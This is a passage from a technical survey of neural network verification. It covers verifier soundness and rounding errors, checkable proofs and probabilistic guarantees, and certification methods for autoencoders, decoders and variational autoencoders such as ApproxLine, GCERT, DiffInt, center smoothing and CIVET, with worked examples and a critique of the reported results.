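Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so they are little evidence of whether its proofs are correct. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. A result outside the bounds would expose a bug, but sampling can miss bugs that matter only at a few inputs.

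No verdict from Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV or two other tools was found to be wrong. This is impressive for Vibecheck, given how its developers wrote it. Some of its 1,947 claimed proofs could still be wrong, though, since the result means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

### Rounding errors

Some wrong verdicts come from rounding rather than programming mistakes. The theory behind the verifiers uses exact real numbers, but computers round nearly every result. Rounding affects the verifier and the network separately.

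A verifier that computes an upper bound in ordinary floating-point arithmetic may round it down to below the true maximum. The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down so that the interval can only get wider. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound in this respect on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

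Outward rounding protects the statement about the exact network, but the deployed program may compute a different function. Take the network

h(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 5. In exact arithmetic, h(x) equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output never exceeds 5. But standard 32-bit numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. At x = 5, the computer rounds the sum to 100,000,008 and returns 8.

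The order of operations matters too. A computer that adds 5, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 from left to right gets 8, but it gets 5 if it adds the two large numbers first. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software version or the number of inputs processed together.

The 2025 paper *No Soundness in the Real World* used this to attack verifiers. It built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above can serve as a detector, because a later layer can multiply the difference between 5 and 8 by a large weight. All the verifiers it tested were vulnerable. The networks were designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way. The vulnerability matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat.

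For ordinary networks, a verifier can add a safety margin that covers every possible order. For a sum of n products, a standard result limits the rounding error to

n·u/(1 − n·u) times the sum of the products' absolute values,

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006, so for a neuron with 784 inputs the factor is about 0.00005. The verifier has to carry these errors through all the later layers, but a certificate with a comfortable margin would often survive. If the hardware also adds in 16-bit arithmetic, the factor rises to 0.62, and the margin is too wide to be useful.

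Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, also from 2025, translated 912 verification problems, on networks of up to 170,000 parameters, into C code and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the tools solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%. For now, checking the code therefore covers far fewer networks.

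### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For ReLU networks, such a proof needs a list of the cases and, for each case, nonnegative multipliers that serve as weights for adding up its linear inequalities. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction.

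An earlier section proved that the running example never exceeds 2.5 by splitting the problem into three cases. In the case where the first neuron is off, a violation would have to satisfy these inequalities:

- y1 ≤ 0, because the neuron is off
- y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, the upper line of the second neuron
- x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1, from the input set
- y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5, the violation

Multiplying the first two inequalities by 1 and each of the input limits by 1/2, then adding them, gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which contradicts the last line. A checker has to add up the inequalities, confirm that the three cases cover all possibilities, and check the neuron ranges from which the verifier derived the upper lines.

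The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in its own arithmetic. If the verifier's multipliers are slightly off because of rounding, the sum may fail to give a contradiction, in which case the checker rejects the proof. Rounding errors can therefore leave some true results uncertified, but they don't lead to false certificates.

Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to the verifier Marabou in 2022. They reported that producing proofs for the ACAS Xu networks almost always succeeded and added little to the running time. Larger networks may be more of a problem, because the proof grows with the number of cases. If a verifier needs 200,000 cases and stores one multiplier for each of 3,000 neurons in every case, the proof contains 600 million numbers. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs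 as a long-term goal for the competition, but no edition has required them yet.

Proof checking would have exposed the false claims on SoundnessBench. But the proof would be about the exact network, so h would pass the check and still return 8.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Some methods give up certainty to handle larger networks. PT-LiRPA (probabilistically tightened linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis) modifies the linear bounding methods by running the network on random inputs and estimating the ranges of the hidden neurons from the resulting values. These ranges are narrower than the ones the linear bounding methods compute, so the output bounds are tighter.

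Suppose sampling on the running example gives the range [−1.9, 1.9] for both neurons, while the true range is [−2, 2]. The upper line becomes z/2 + 0.95, and the bound on the output falls from 3 to 2.9. The calculation is valid wherever both neurons stay within their estimated ranges, which is 99.5% of the square. The other 0.5% lies in the four corners, where the neurons take their most extreme values. In this example the bound also holds in the corners, but in general the excluded inputs are the ones most likely to violate the bound.

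With 10,000 random inputs, the chance that the observed range of one neuron misses more than 0.1% of the input set is about 1 in 2,000. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, however, each range could miss a different 0.1%, and together the ranges could miss every input. A useful guarantee for the whole network therefore needs many more samples or a less pessimistic way of combining the neurons.

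NNV's probabilistic method relies on conformal prediction and examines only the network's outputs. It starts from a rough guess at the output set, draws m new random inputs, and measures how far each output lies outside the guess. Enlarging the guess by the k-th smallest of these distances gives a set that contains the output of another random input with probability at least k/(m + 1). With m = 9,999 and k = 9,990, this bound is 99.9%.

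For the running example, we could draw 9,999 inputs uniformly at random from the square and use the largest output, typically about 1.9996, as an upper bound. This bound does not hold for every input, since f(1, 0) = 2. Conformal prediction supports the weaker claim that the output for a new input, drawn in the same way, exceeds the bound with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

That figure averages over all the samples we might have drawn. Our bound could have come from an unlucky sample, but the chance of drawing one whose bound is exceeded on more than 0.1% of the square is about 1 in 20,000. This guarantee involves two probabilities, one for the sample and one for the share of inputs covered, and neither is the probability that the property holds for every input.

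The number of samples needed for such a guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the network. For a single output, 6,905 samples are enough to cover 99.9% of the inputs with 99.9% confidence.

NNV's 2025 results on CIFAR-100 look like what a probabilistic method would produce. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 100. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed the small tolerance for counterexamples, 19 of the 190 verdicts were wrong. NNV had accepted 19 of the 29 properties with a known counterexample and all 171 of the others. Its developers don't specify which benchmarks they used the probabilistic method on, so the errors may have another cause. But random samples from a box with 3,072 dimensions would almost certainly miss the few inputs that an attack finds, and a probabilistic guarantee can hold even when such inputs exist.

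## Certifying the reconstructions of autoencoders and the outputs of decoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns the code into an output of the original size. The code is too short to keep every detail, so training favours the features that the training data share. Engineers use autoencoders to clean up noisy signals. They also use them to detect anomalies, because an input that the network reconstructs badly probably differs from the training data. A decoder alone can also generate a new image from any code.

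If the encoder and decoder both use ReLUs, the autoencoder r(x) = decoder(encoder(x)) is an ordinary ReLU network. The methods of the earlier sections therefore apply to it, but the property to prove is different.

### Three properties of a reconstruction

A user may want a certificate for any of these:

- Stability: for every x in a set around x0, the reconstruction r(x) stays within a distance δ of r(x0).
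- Low error on normal data: for every x near a normal example, r(x) is within a distance t of x itself.
- High error on anomalies: for every x in a set of abnormal inputs, r(x) is further than t from x.

A network that returns the same image for every input is perfectly stable but reconstructs most inputs badly. If a network returns its input unchanged, its error is zero everywhere, so it never detects an anomaly. Low error does imply some stability, because if the errors at x and x0 are both at most t, the two reconstructions differ by at most 2t plus the distance from x to x0.

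Stability already has the form that verifiers accept, but the two error properties compare the output with the input, which varies over the set. Adding layers that compute e(x) = r(x) − x puts these properties in that form. The formulas for x and |x| from the previous sections let a ReLU network carry x past its hidden layers and compute the absolute value of each error. Averaging these values gives the mean absolute error as a single output. Proving low error then requires an upper bound on this output, and proving high error requires a lower bound.

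It matters that the subtraction happens inside the network. Take an autoencoder with two inputs and a code of one number:

c = ReLU((x1 + x2)/2), r(x) = (c, c).

For nonnegative inputs, the autoencoder's mean absolute error is |x1 − x2|/2, so it reproduces any input with two equal coordinates exactly. If both inputs vary between 0.4 and 0.6, so does c, and subtracting the interval for x1 from the interval for c puts the first error in [−0.2, 0.2]. A zonotope or a linear bound retains the dependence of c on x1 and gives the error as (x2 − x1)/2, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. With a threshold of 0.2, the verifier can certify low error on this box. It can certify high error on the box with x1 between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, where the mean error is at least 0.4.

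### The digit autoencoder

Kopetzki and Günnemann tested the first property, stability, on the digit autoencoder from the first section, letting each of the 784 input pixels vary by 0.001. They over-approximated the range of every output pixel with RsO and under-approximated it with RsU. They allowed at most 1,000 zonotopes in total and let a layer split any one zonotope into at most 100, so RsO uses a box instead once a zonotope has seven unstable neurons.

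The two sets of ranges were nearly equal. The true range of each pixel lies between them, so both must be close to exact. The agreement appears in a plot, with no number given for the remaining gap.

A rough calculation shows how the billion sampled corners from the first section could give ranges only about half as wide. The network is probably close to affine on such a small box, so each output pixel is roughly a weighted sum of the input changes and reaches its maximum only if every change has the right sign. If n inputs have equal weight and the maximum output change is n, a random corner typically changes the output by about √n, and the best of a billion corners changes it by about six times that. This is half the maximum if n is 144, and only a fifth if all 784 pixels count equally. Random corners are a weak baseline, though, because the signs of the gradient give the best corner of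 an affine network in one step. A gradient attack would probably have come much closer to the maximum.

The paper gives the sizes of the three hidden layers as 30, 60 and 30 neurons in its description of the setup, but as 60, 30 and 60 in its analysis. The second version has the narrow middle layer usual in autoencoders. The network has at most 150 hidden neurons. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. The experiment shows that tight bounds on a whole reconstructed image are possible, but it does not show that they stay tight for larger networks or visible changes.

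### Repairing a faulty signal

For a denoising autoencoder, the natural target is the clean signal x0. The input set contains noisy versions of x0, and each reconstruction should stay close to x0. Since x0 is constant, this is again an ordinary output bound.

In *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, Pal and Johnson (2022) studied an autoencoder for a control system. A sensor records a signal of 100 time samples, the autoencoder reconstructs it, and a controller acts on the result. Voltage spikes in the sensor can add a short, large error at a random moment. Pal and Johnson represented the possible faulty signals as a star set, propagated it through the five-layer network with NNV, and compared the output bounds with two tolerances around the clean signal.

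In their one worked example, all 100 samples stayed within ±0.0389 of the clean signal, and 95 stayed within ±0.0233, which they call a percentage robustness of 95%. They also report an un-robustness grade, which is the largest deviation from the clean signal divided by the tolerance. For the narrower tolerance, they subtract the worst sample's lower output bound, 0.6695, from 0.7057 and divide by 0.0233 to get a grade of 1.55. They describe 0.7057 as the lower limit of the permitted range, but that would put the clean signal at 0.7290 and the deviation at 0.0595, which exceeds the wider tolerance that all the samples met. 0.7057 is more likely the clean signal itself, in which case the grade is correct despite the mislabelling.

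The 95% is a share of the time samples in one signal with one spike, not a share of the faults the network can handle. A controller that can't tolerate any value outside the limits would need 100%. The input set is also easy, because a spike at a known moment changes only one coordinate and the faulty signals therefore form a line segment. Pal and Johnson present their work as the first verification of an autoencoder, although Kopetzki and Günnemann's analysis dates from 2020.

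### From pixels to latent codes

A small box around an image contains only images that look almost the same, but a decoder can represent larger changes. If e1 is the code of a face turned to the left and e2 is the code of its mirror image, the codes on the segment between them often decode to the same face at intermediate angles. A verifier can connect the decoder to a second network, such as one that detects whether the person is bald, and check whether the classification stays the same along the whole segment.

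The input set is then one-dimensional, but the images it produces follow a strongly curved path through pixel space, which is a problem for methods that enclose them in one convex set. Any convex set that contains the two end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure with two half-visible faces, and the detector's output on that image is irrelevant. Mirman and colleagues tried two zonotope methods, including DeepZ, on whole segments for a digit decoder, and neither could prove anything. Cutting the segment into short pieces first would make the convex sets much smaller, as input splitting does for the competition's cgan benchmark.

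ExactLine avoids convex sets by following the path exactly, but the number of pieces can grow too large for a good decoder. ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, which later work calls GenProve, replaces some of the pieces by boxes:

1. It cuts each segment wherever a ReLU switches, as ExactLine does, and passes boxes through the layer by interval arithmetic.
2. Before each convolutional layer, it looks for chains of more than 1,000 connected points. It walks along such a chain and encloses short neighbouring segments in a common box.
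3. It stops enlarging a box when it meets a long segment or has absorbed a set share of the chain, and then starts a new one further along.

The method keeps long segments exact because boxing them would add the most error. It is the same as ExactLine if it never boxes anything, and the same as plain interval arithmetic if it boxes the first segment.

### Bounds on a fraction of the segment

ApproxLine can prove that a property holds on the whole segment. It can also bound the fraction of the segment on which the property holds, by recording how much of the original segment each piece represents.

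In the running example, the segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) has three pieces, which make up 25%, 50% and 25% of its length. The two hidden neurons map the first piece to the point (0, 0), the second to the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the third to the segment from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). If ApproxLine encloses the first two in a box, where the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's is 0, then the network's output is somewhere between 0 and 1 on 75% of the original segment and rises evenly from 1 to 2 on the rest.

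The whole box and half of the last piece satisfy the property f ≤ 1.5, so the fraction is exactly 87.5%. For f ≤ 0.5, the box may lie partly or wholly inside the limit, so the method can only bound the fraction between 0% and 75%, while the true value is 50%.

The fraction is also the probability that a random point on the segment has the property, but these bounds on it are certain. An interval obtained by sampling may be wrong, and sampling would need about 3.8 million images to give an interval of width 0.002 at 99.99% confidence for a fraction near one half.

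Mirman and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, using a 74,128-neuron decoder and a 24,676-neuron detector for 40 attributes. For segments between pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the bounds averaged less than 0.002 in width, and the analysis took under 30 seconds. Sampling often exceeded the 60-second limit, and the exact method often ran out of memory. On the smaller digit task, the exact method finished but took more than twice as long.

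For a turning head, 32 of the 40 attributes provably keep their value along the whole segment. Moving a code in a direction that adds a moustache provably leaves 30 attributes unchanged, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" keeps its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that segment, so the detector's output differs on about a sixth of it.

### Whether the decoder shows the real change

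All these certificates cover the images the decoder produces. If the detector's output changes halfway along, the detector may be unstable, or the decoder may have produced an image of a different person. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this by saying that they verify the mutual consistency of the two networks when neither is trusted.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a segment between two codes may not follow the intended change. Along a segment meant to turn a head, the face's apparent gender may also change. A path from an image to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. For many changes, such as a lying dog standing up, there may be no second photograph to encode as the segment's other end.

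Their framework, GCERT, tries to train these faults away. It requires two things of a decoder:

- Independence means that each direction in the space of codes changes one feature only. GCERT computes how every pixel responds to small changes in the code, separates the main effects from noise, and decomposes them into directions at right angles to each other.
- Continuity means that the image changes at a limited rate, neither too fast nor too slowly, as the code moves. GCERT adds a penalty to the decoder's training that pulls each intermediate image towards a weighted average of the two end images.

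The input set is the line segment that starts at the original code and extends in one direction, and an existing verifier checks the decoder's outputs over it. Exact results require a piecewise linear decoder, so Yuan and colleagues replace the usual smooth last layer with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

ApproxLine bounded the share of changed images for which a face-recognition network still gives the same answer. The bounds were 97.6–100% for turning the head, 90.3–95.2% for changing the nose, and 60.3–69.7% for opening or closing the eyes or adding glasses. On 500 driving scenes, an incomplete verifier certified the steering decision for 96.2% under light artificial fog and 61.7% under heavy fog.

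A comparison with DeepG, a verifier for geometric changes, shows the difficulty with such results. For digits rotated by up to 30° either way, GCERT's pixel ranges averaged 0.075 in width and DeepG's 0.120. The results section describes this as a reduction of around 40%, while the introduction's figure of 60% apparently expresses the same gap relative to GCERT's ranges, since DeepG's are 60% wider. But DeepG computes its ranges from the geometric formula and encloses every true rotation, whereas GCERT's ranges enclose the digits that its decoder generates. If the decoder leaves out some real rotations, that will also make GCERT's ranges narrower.

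Yuan and colleagues argue that independence and continuity together make the segment contain exactly the intended images. However, their definition of continuity relies on a distance in meaning between images, for which they have no formula, and their training penalty encourages continuity without guaranteeing it. They checked continuity on geometric changes by sampling points from random segments. All 10,000 checks passed, but sampling can't prove that continuity holds everywhere. The penalty is also smallest when the middle image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images, which for a turning head is the double exposure again. The decoder's ordinary training has to counteract this pull toward blending.

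Even with a perfect decoder, a real photograph of the head at an intermediate angle will almost never lie exactly on the decoded path, because the lighting or a few hairs will differ. Covering real photographs would require a proof for a small box around every decoded image. The input set would then have thousands of dimensions instead of one, and the approach would lose its main advantage.

### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

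Anomaly detection relies on the third property, high error on abnormal inputs. The small autoencoder above can lack this property. If each training point has two equal coordinates between 0 and 1, the input (100, 100) is an extreme anomaly, but the network reconstructs it perfectly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum reconstructs some points perfectly even arbitrarily far from the training data. Such a network projects inputs onto a flat subspace that fits the training data, so any point on that subspace has zero error. ReLU networks can behave the same way outside the data. Far enough along a straight line, no further ReLU switches on or off, so the network is affine from there on and may keep reconstructing its inputs accurately.

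They found similar failures in a convolutional autoencoder for images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They searched a grid of codes and found one whose decoded image looked like none of the three digits. That image had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. These errors are presumably sums over the pixels, because the mean squared error of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. An autoencoder for the digits 0 and 1 produced a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while the minimum for normal images was 1.61.

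Whether the failure occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and the problem regions could vanish after one pass through the data and reappear after the next. A test on known anomalies could easily miss them. A single anomaly with low error disproves the claim that all anomalies have high error. A verifier can still certify high error on a particular box of abnormal inputs, but nobody knows how to specify the set of all inputs unlike the training data.

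### A detector with a certified lower bound

One way round this is to design the autoencoder so that it can't follow an input far outside the data. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) does this with DiffInt, a model for tables of numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. DiffInt's encoder learns 200 boxes in the input space and computes a soft membership for each, which is near 1 well inside the box and falls towards 0 outside. The code is these memberships divided by their sum, so it records only how well each box fits the input compared with the others.

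Suppose there is one feature, with a box A from −0.5 to 0.1 and a box B from −0.1 to 0.5, and each membership fades over a distance of about 0.1, as in DiffInt. At x = 0.9 both memberships are tiny, but B's is 54 times A's, so the code is about 2% A and 98% B. The code is almost exactly the same at x = 1 and barely changes farther from the boxes, so the reconstruction barely changes either. If the decoder turns this code into 0.4, the error is about 0.5 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 1, and it keeps growing as x moves away from the boxes.

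The theorem turns this into a bound for d features. If an input lies beyond all the boxes, its code is close to a fixed code f0, and

mean absolute error ≥ (average distance per feature from x to decoder(f0)) − L·κ/√d.

Here κ limits how far the code can be from f0, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the decoder. The reference reconstruction depends on which side the input leaves the boxes. Diop and Plantevit describe a single fixed code, but in the example above an input far to the left gives 98% A instead.

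To keep L small for the certificate, the decoder needs normalised weights and can't use some common layers. These restrictions make detection less accurate. The table shows AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal input.

| Data set | Ordinary decoder | Certified decoder |
|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.891 | 0.744 |
| wbc | 0.930 | 0.903 |
| ionosphere | 0.953 | 0.828 |
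| pima | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| cardio | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| satimage-2 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Mean | 0.908 | 0.851 |

DiffInt's reported accuracy has the best average rank among 23 detectors on 48 data sets, but this result comes from the ordinary decoder, for which the bound isn't proved.

The theorem's other limitation is that it requires the input to lie beyond all the boxes in every feature that the boxes restrict. A fraudulent payment might have an abnormal amount but an ordinary time, place and currency, in which case the theorem gives no bound on the error. It shows only that the boxes the input violates lose weight in the code. In tests with the certified decoder, the inequality held for every input that lay outside all the boxes in at least one feature, but the theorem does not guarantee this for many of these inputs.

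DiffInt's bound is therefore compatible with Bouman and Heskes's counterexamples. The bound covers inputs that are extreme in every relevant feature, which are the easiest anomalies to recognise. It does not cover a mixture of a 0 and a 1, because each pixel value is normal on its own.

### Center smoothing

Researchers have so far computed exact bounds on reconstructions only for small networks or thin input sets. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, works with a network of any size because it only requires running the network. It applies to any outputs with a defined distance between them, including whole images. Its guarantee holds only with high probability.

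The method replaces the network with a smoothed version. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them, and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The smoothed version outputs the centre of that ball.

To see why this output is stable, suppose the input moves by at most ε and the noise has standard deviation ε in each coordinate. Any set of outputs with a probability above 84.1% at the original input then has a probability above 50% at the new one. Let R be the radius of a ball around the original centre that contains slightly more than 84.1% of the outputs at the original input. At the new input, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs, so the smallest ball that contains half has a radius of at most R. The two balls overlap because their probabilities at the new input add up to more than 100%. Their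 centres are therefore at most 2R apart. In practice, the method estimates the centre and R from samples, which loosens the bound and adds a small chance that it is wrong.

Unlike the conformal method in the previous section, this certificate covers every input within distance ε, including one that an adversary picks. The only uncertainty comes from the sampled noise. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed network, not to the original autoencoder. It also requires the network to handle noise much larger than the change being certified. For an image of 784 pixels, noise with standard deviation ε moves a typical copy about 28ε from the original, and the network has to reconstruct images well at that distance. If it can't, the outputs scatter, R grows, and the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful.

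## Certifying variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. For each latent dimension, the encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) from the input x. The VAE samples a code z from the Gaussians with these parameters, and the decoder g turns z into a reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, called the prior, so that codes sampled from the prior also decode to realistic outputs.

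If a system always uses the mean as the code, the VAE is an ordinary autoencoder, and the methods of the previous section apply. If it samples, the same input gives a different reconstruction each time. A Gaussian can produce any code, however rarely, so a certificate has to allow a small probability of failure δ. An input set X now leads to a set of distributions, one for each input, and the certificate takes this form:

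for every x in X, the error of g(z) is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ.

An adversary can choose x but not the random draw. The probability comes from the formula for a Gaussian, so it has no sampling uncertainty, unlike in center smoothing. But an adversary who can submit the same input repeatedly may eventually get a draw that fails. If each run fails with probability 5%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs is 64%.

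### Lipschitz-VAEs

Barrett and colleagues compare the reconstructions of two inputs, each decoded from its own random code. A VAE is (r, ε)-robust to a change from x to x′ if the two reconstructions lie within distance r of each other with probability greater than ε. Here ε is a probability, not the size of a box. The robustness margin at x is the largest distance s such that the VAE is (r, ε)-robust to every change from x to a point closer than s.

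Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant b, and the standard deviations are a fixed vector σ. A lower bound on the margin follows in four steps:

1. The reconstructions differ by at most a·‖z′ − z‖, so it is enough that ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r/a with the required probability.
2. The difference z′ − z is Gaussian. Its mean has length at most b·s, and its variance in dimension j is 2σ_j².
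3. Its expected squared length is therefore at most b²s² + 2‖σ‖². Barrett and colleagues use the looser b²s² + 4‖σ‖².
4. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a limit with probability at most its average divided by that limit. The failure probability is thus at most (b²s² + 4‖σ‖²)·a²/r².

Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for s gives

margin ≥ √((1 − ε)·r²/a² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

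If the expression under the root is negative, this bound certifies nothing. Markov's inequality is loose when ε is close to 1, so Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound from the chi-squared distribution and take the larger of the two.

Their experiments on MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, use r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ten latent dimensions. The table shows their theorem's results for ‖σ‖ = 0.1 when the encoder and decoder have the same Lipschitz constant. The last column replaces both bounds with an exact chi-squared calculation for the random part of z′ − z, assuming equal standard deviations in all ten dimensions.

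| Lipschitz constant | Probability ε | Margin from the theorem | Margin with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 95% | none | 0.06 |

So the theorem gives away a good deal, especially at high probabilities, and better arithmetic would recover it without changing the network.

Even the improved margins are modest. A change of Euclidean length 0.22, spread evenly over 784 pixels, alters each pixel by about two of the 255 grey levels. The permitted change in the reconstruction is very large. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical digit is roughly 9.4 from an all-black image. With r = 8, the certificate allows the reconstruction to move most of that distance, and half the time it may move further than 8.

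Barrett and colleagues estimated the actual margins with attacks and found them larger than the certified ones in every case. Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE. Lower Lipschitz constants increased the margins but made the reconstructions less accurate. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10, because lower ones made the reconstructions too inaccurate and networks with higher ones were no more robust than standard networks.

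They show this loss only in a plot of likelihoods, but Xu and colleagues later quantified it on CIFAR-10. A standard convolutional VAE had a mean squared error of 0.0041, and two Lipschitz versions had errors of 0.0083 and 0.0112.

The guarantee also restricts the architecture. Every layer needs orthonormal weights multiplied by a fixed factor, and the hidden layers use GroupSort instead of ReLU. For the margin to hold for all inputs, the standard deviation must also be fixed or bounded. In return, the user knows the margin before training. The restrictions also make the codes spread far beyond the prior, so the decoder often cannot turn random codes from the prior into meaningful outputs. Giving the prior penalty more weight reduces this problem.

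### Properties of whole distributions

A more general approach is to verify the output distribution itself. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) take a set of input distributions and a network whose layers may be random. They aim to prove that some function of the output distribution, such as an average error, stays below a limit for every input distribution in the set.

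For a VAE, let c(z) be the error of the decoder's output for code z. Choose any function λ of the code. Then, for every input,

average of c(z) ≤ (largest average of λ(z) over the inputs) + (largest value of c(z) − λ(z) over the codes).

This holds because c = λ + (c − λ), and an average can't exceed a maximum. The first term involves only the encoder and the second only the decoder. Berrada and colleagues call λ a functional multiplier. Deeper networks have one for each layer, and the multipliers are optimized by gradient descent to tighten the bound.

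Suppose there is one latent dimension, with means in [−0.1, 0.1], standard deviations of at most 0.5 and error c(z) = z². The method needs a bounded range of codes, so we cut each Gaussian off at three standard deviations, which leaves codes between −1.6 and 1.6. With λ = 0, the bound is 1.6² = 2.56, the largest error any code can have. A linear λ doesn't improve it. With λ(z) = z², the second term is zero and the first is at most 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. Every λ gives a valid bound, and the best λ gives the exact answer, but finding and evaluating the best λ can be as hard as solving the original problem.

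Berrada and colleagues' worked example contains a slip. The example reduces to finding an upper bound on the average of e^(−X), where X follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. They report 0.37, but they use 1 as the mean of X, and truncation lowers the mean to 0.54. The true average is 0.61, so 0.37 can't be an upper bound. With the correct mean, a linear multiplier gives a bound of 0.66, which is still tighter than the bound of 1 that follows from the range of X alone. The slip doesn't affect the theorem.

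They tested the method on Bayesian networks, whose weights are random, and on networks that randomly switch off neurons. On one Bayesian digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, the method certified 74.6% of images, compared with 60.2% for bound propagation, but took about nine minutes instead of 16 seconds. They also state a property for VAEs that limits the expected squared reconstruction error over a set of inputs, but report no experiments on it.

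The cut-off would also matter more for a VAE with many latent dimensions. With 64 dimensions, about 16% of codes have at least one entry more than three standard deviations from its mean, and a certificate for the truncated network wouldn't cover them.

### A box of likely codes

CIVET, the certified training method of Xu and colleagues, reduces the problem to bounding an ordinary decoder. For a given input set, it works as follows:

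1. Interval arithmetic bounds the encoder's means and standard deviations over the input set.
2. CIVET chooses a box S of codes, called a support set, that has probability at least 1 − δ under every Gaussian within those bounds.
3. Interval arithmetic on the decoder gives an upper bound T on the error over all codes in S.

The theorem guarantees that, for each input in the set, the error is then at most T with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the input's code falls in S with at least that probability, and the error is at most T whenever the code is in S.

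This is also a special case of the bound with functional multipliers. Let c(z) be 1 if the error exceeds T and 0 otherwise, and let λ(z) be 0 inside S and 1 outside. The average of λ is at most δ, and c − λ is never positive, so the probability of an error above T is at most δ.

The remaining step is to choose the box. Suppose the means again lie in [−0.1, 0.1] and the standard deviations are at most 0.5, with δ = 0.05. A Gaussian has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Extending the range of means by 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 on each side gives [−1.08, 1.08], which contains the central 95% interval of every reachable distribution.

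This box is larger than necessary. If the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the upper end is 1.96 standard deviations away but the lower end is 2.36, and the box holds 96.6% of the probability. CIVET looks for the smallest symmetric extension for which the box still holds 95% in the worst case. The worst case has the largest standard deviation, because widening a Gaussian moves probability out of the box. Its mean is at one end of the range, because moving the mean off centre loses more probability on the near side than it gains on the far side.

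If the extension is k standard deviations, the condition is

Φ(k) − Φ(−k − 0.4) ≥ 0.95,

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below k, and 0.4 is the width of the range of means in standard deviations. A binary search gives k ≈ 1.80, so the box is [−1.00, 1.00]. For the mean 0.1, it misses 3.6% above and 1.4% below. If the search stops early, CIVET uses the larger candidate, so the box remains valid.

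For any single input, the d entries of the code are independent. CIVET therefore requires each side of the box to hold probability (1 − δ)^(1/d), so that the whole box holds probability 1 − δ.

### What CIVET achieves

Every step has a gradient, so training can reduce T directly. CIVET normally computes T for three boxes, with δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05. It weights the three values of T by 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15, the probability that each box covers beyond the previous one, and adds the weighted sum to the ordinary training loss.

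The table shows mean squared errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over 10,000 test images each, with δ = 0.05. The perturbation is the largest change to any pixel value. Certified errors come from a verifier based on Berrada and colleagues' framework. The last column gives the higher of the errors from two attacks, one on the code and one on the reconstruction.

| Data and perturbation | Training | Ordinary error | Certified error | Error under attack |
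|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0873 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0922 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0386 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0261 |
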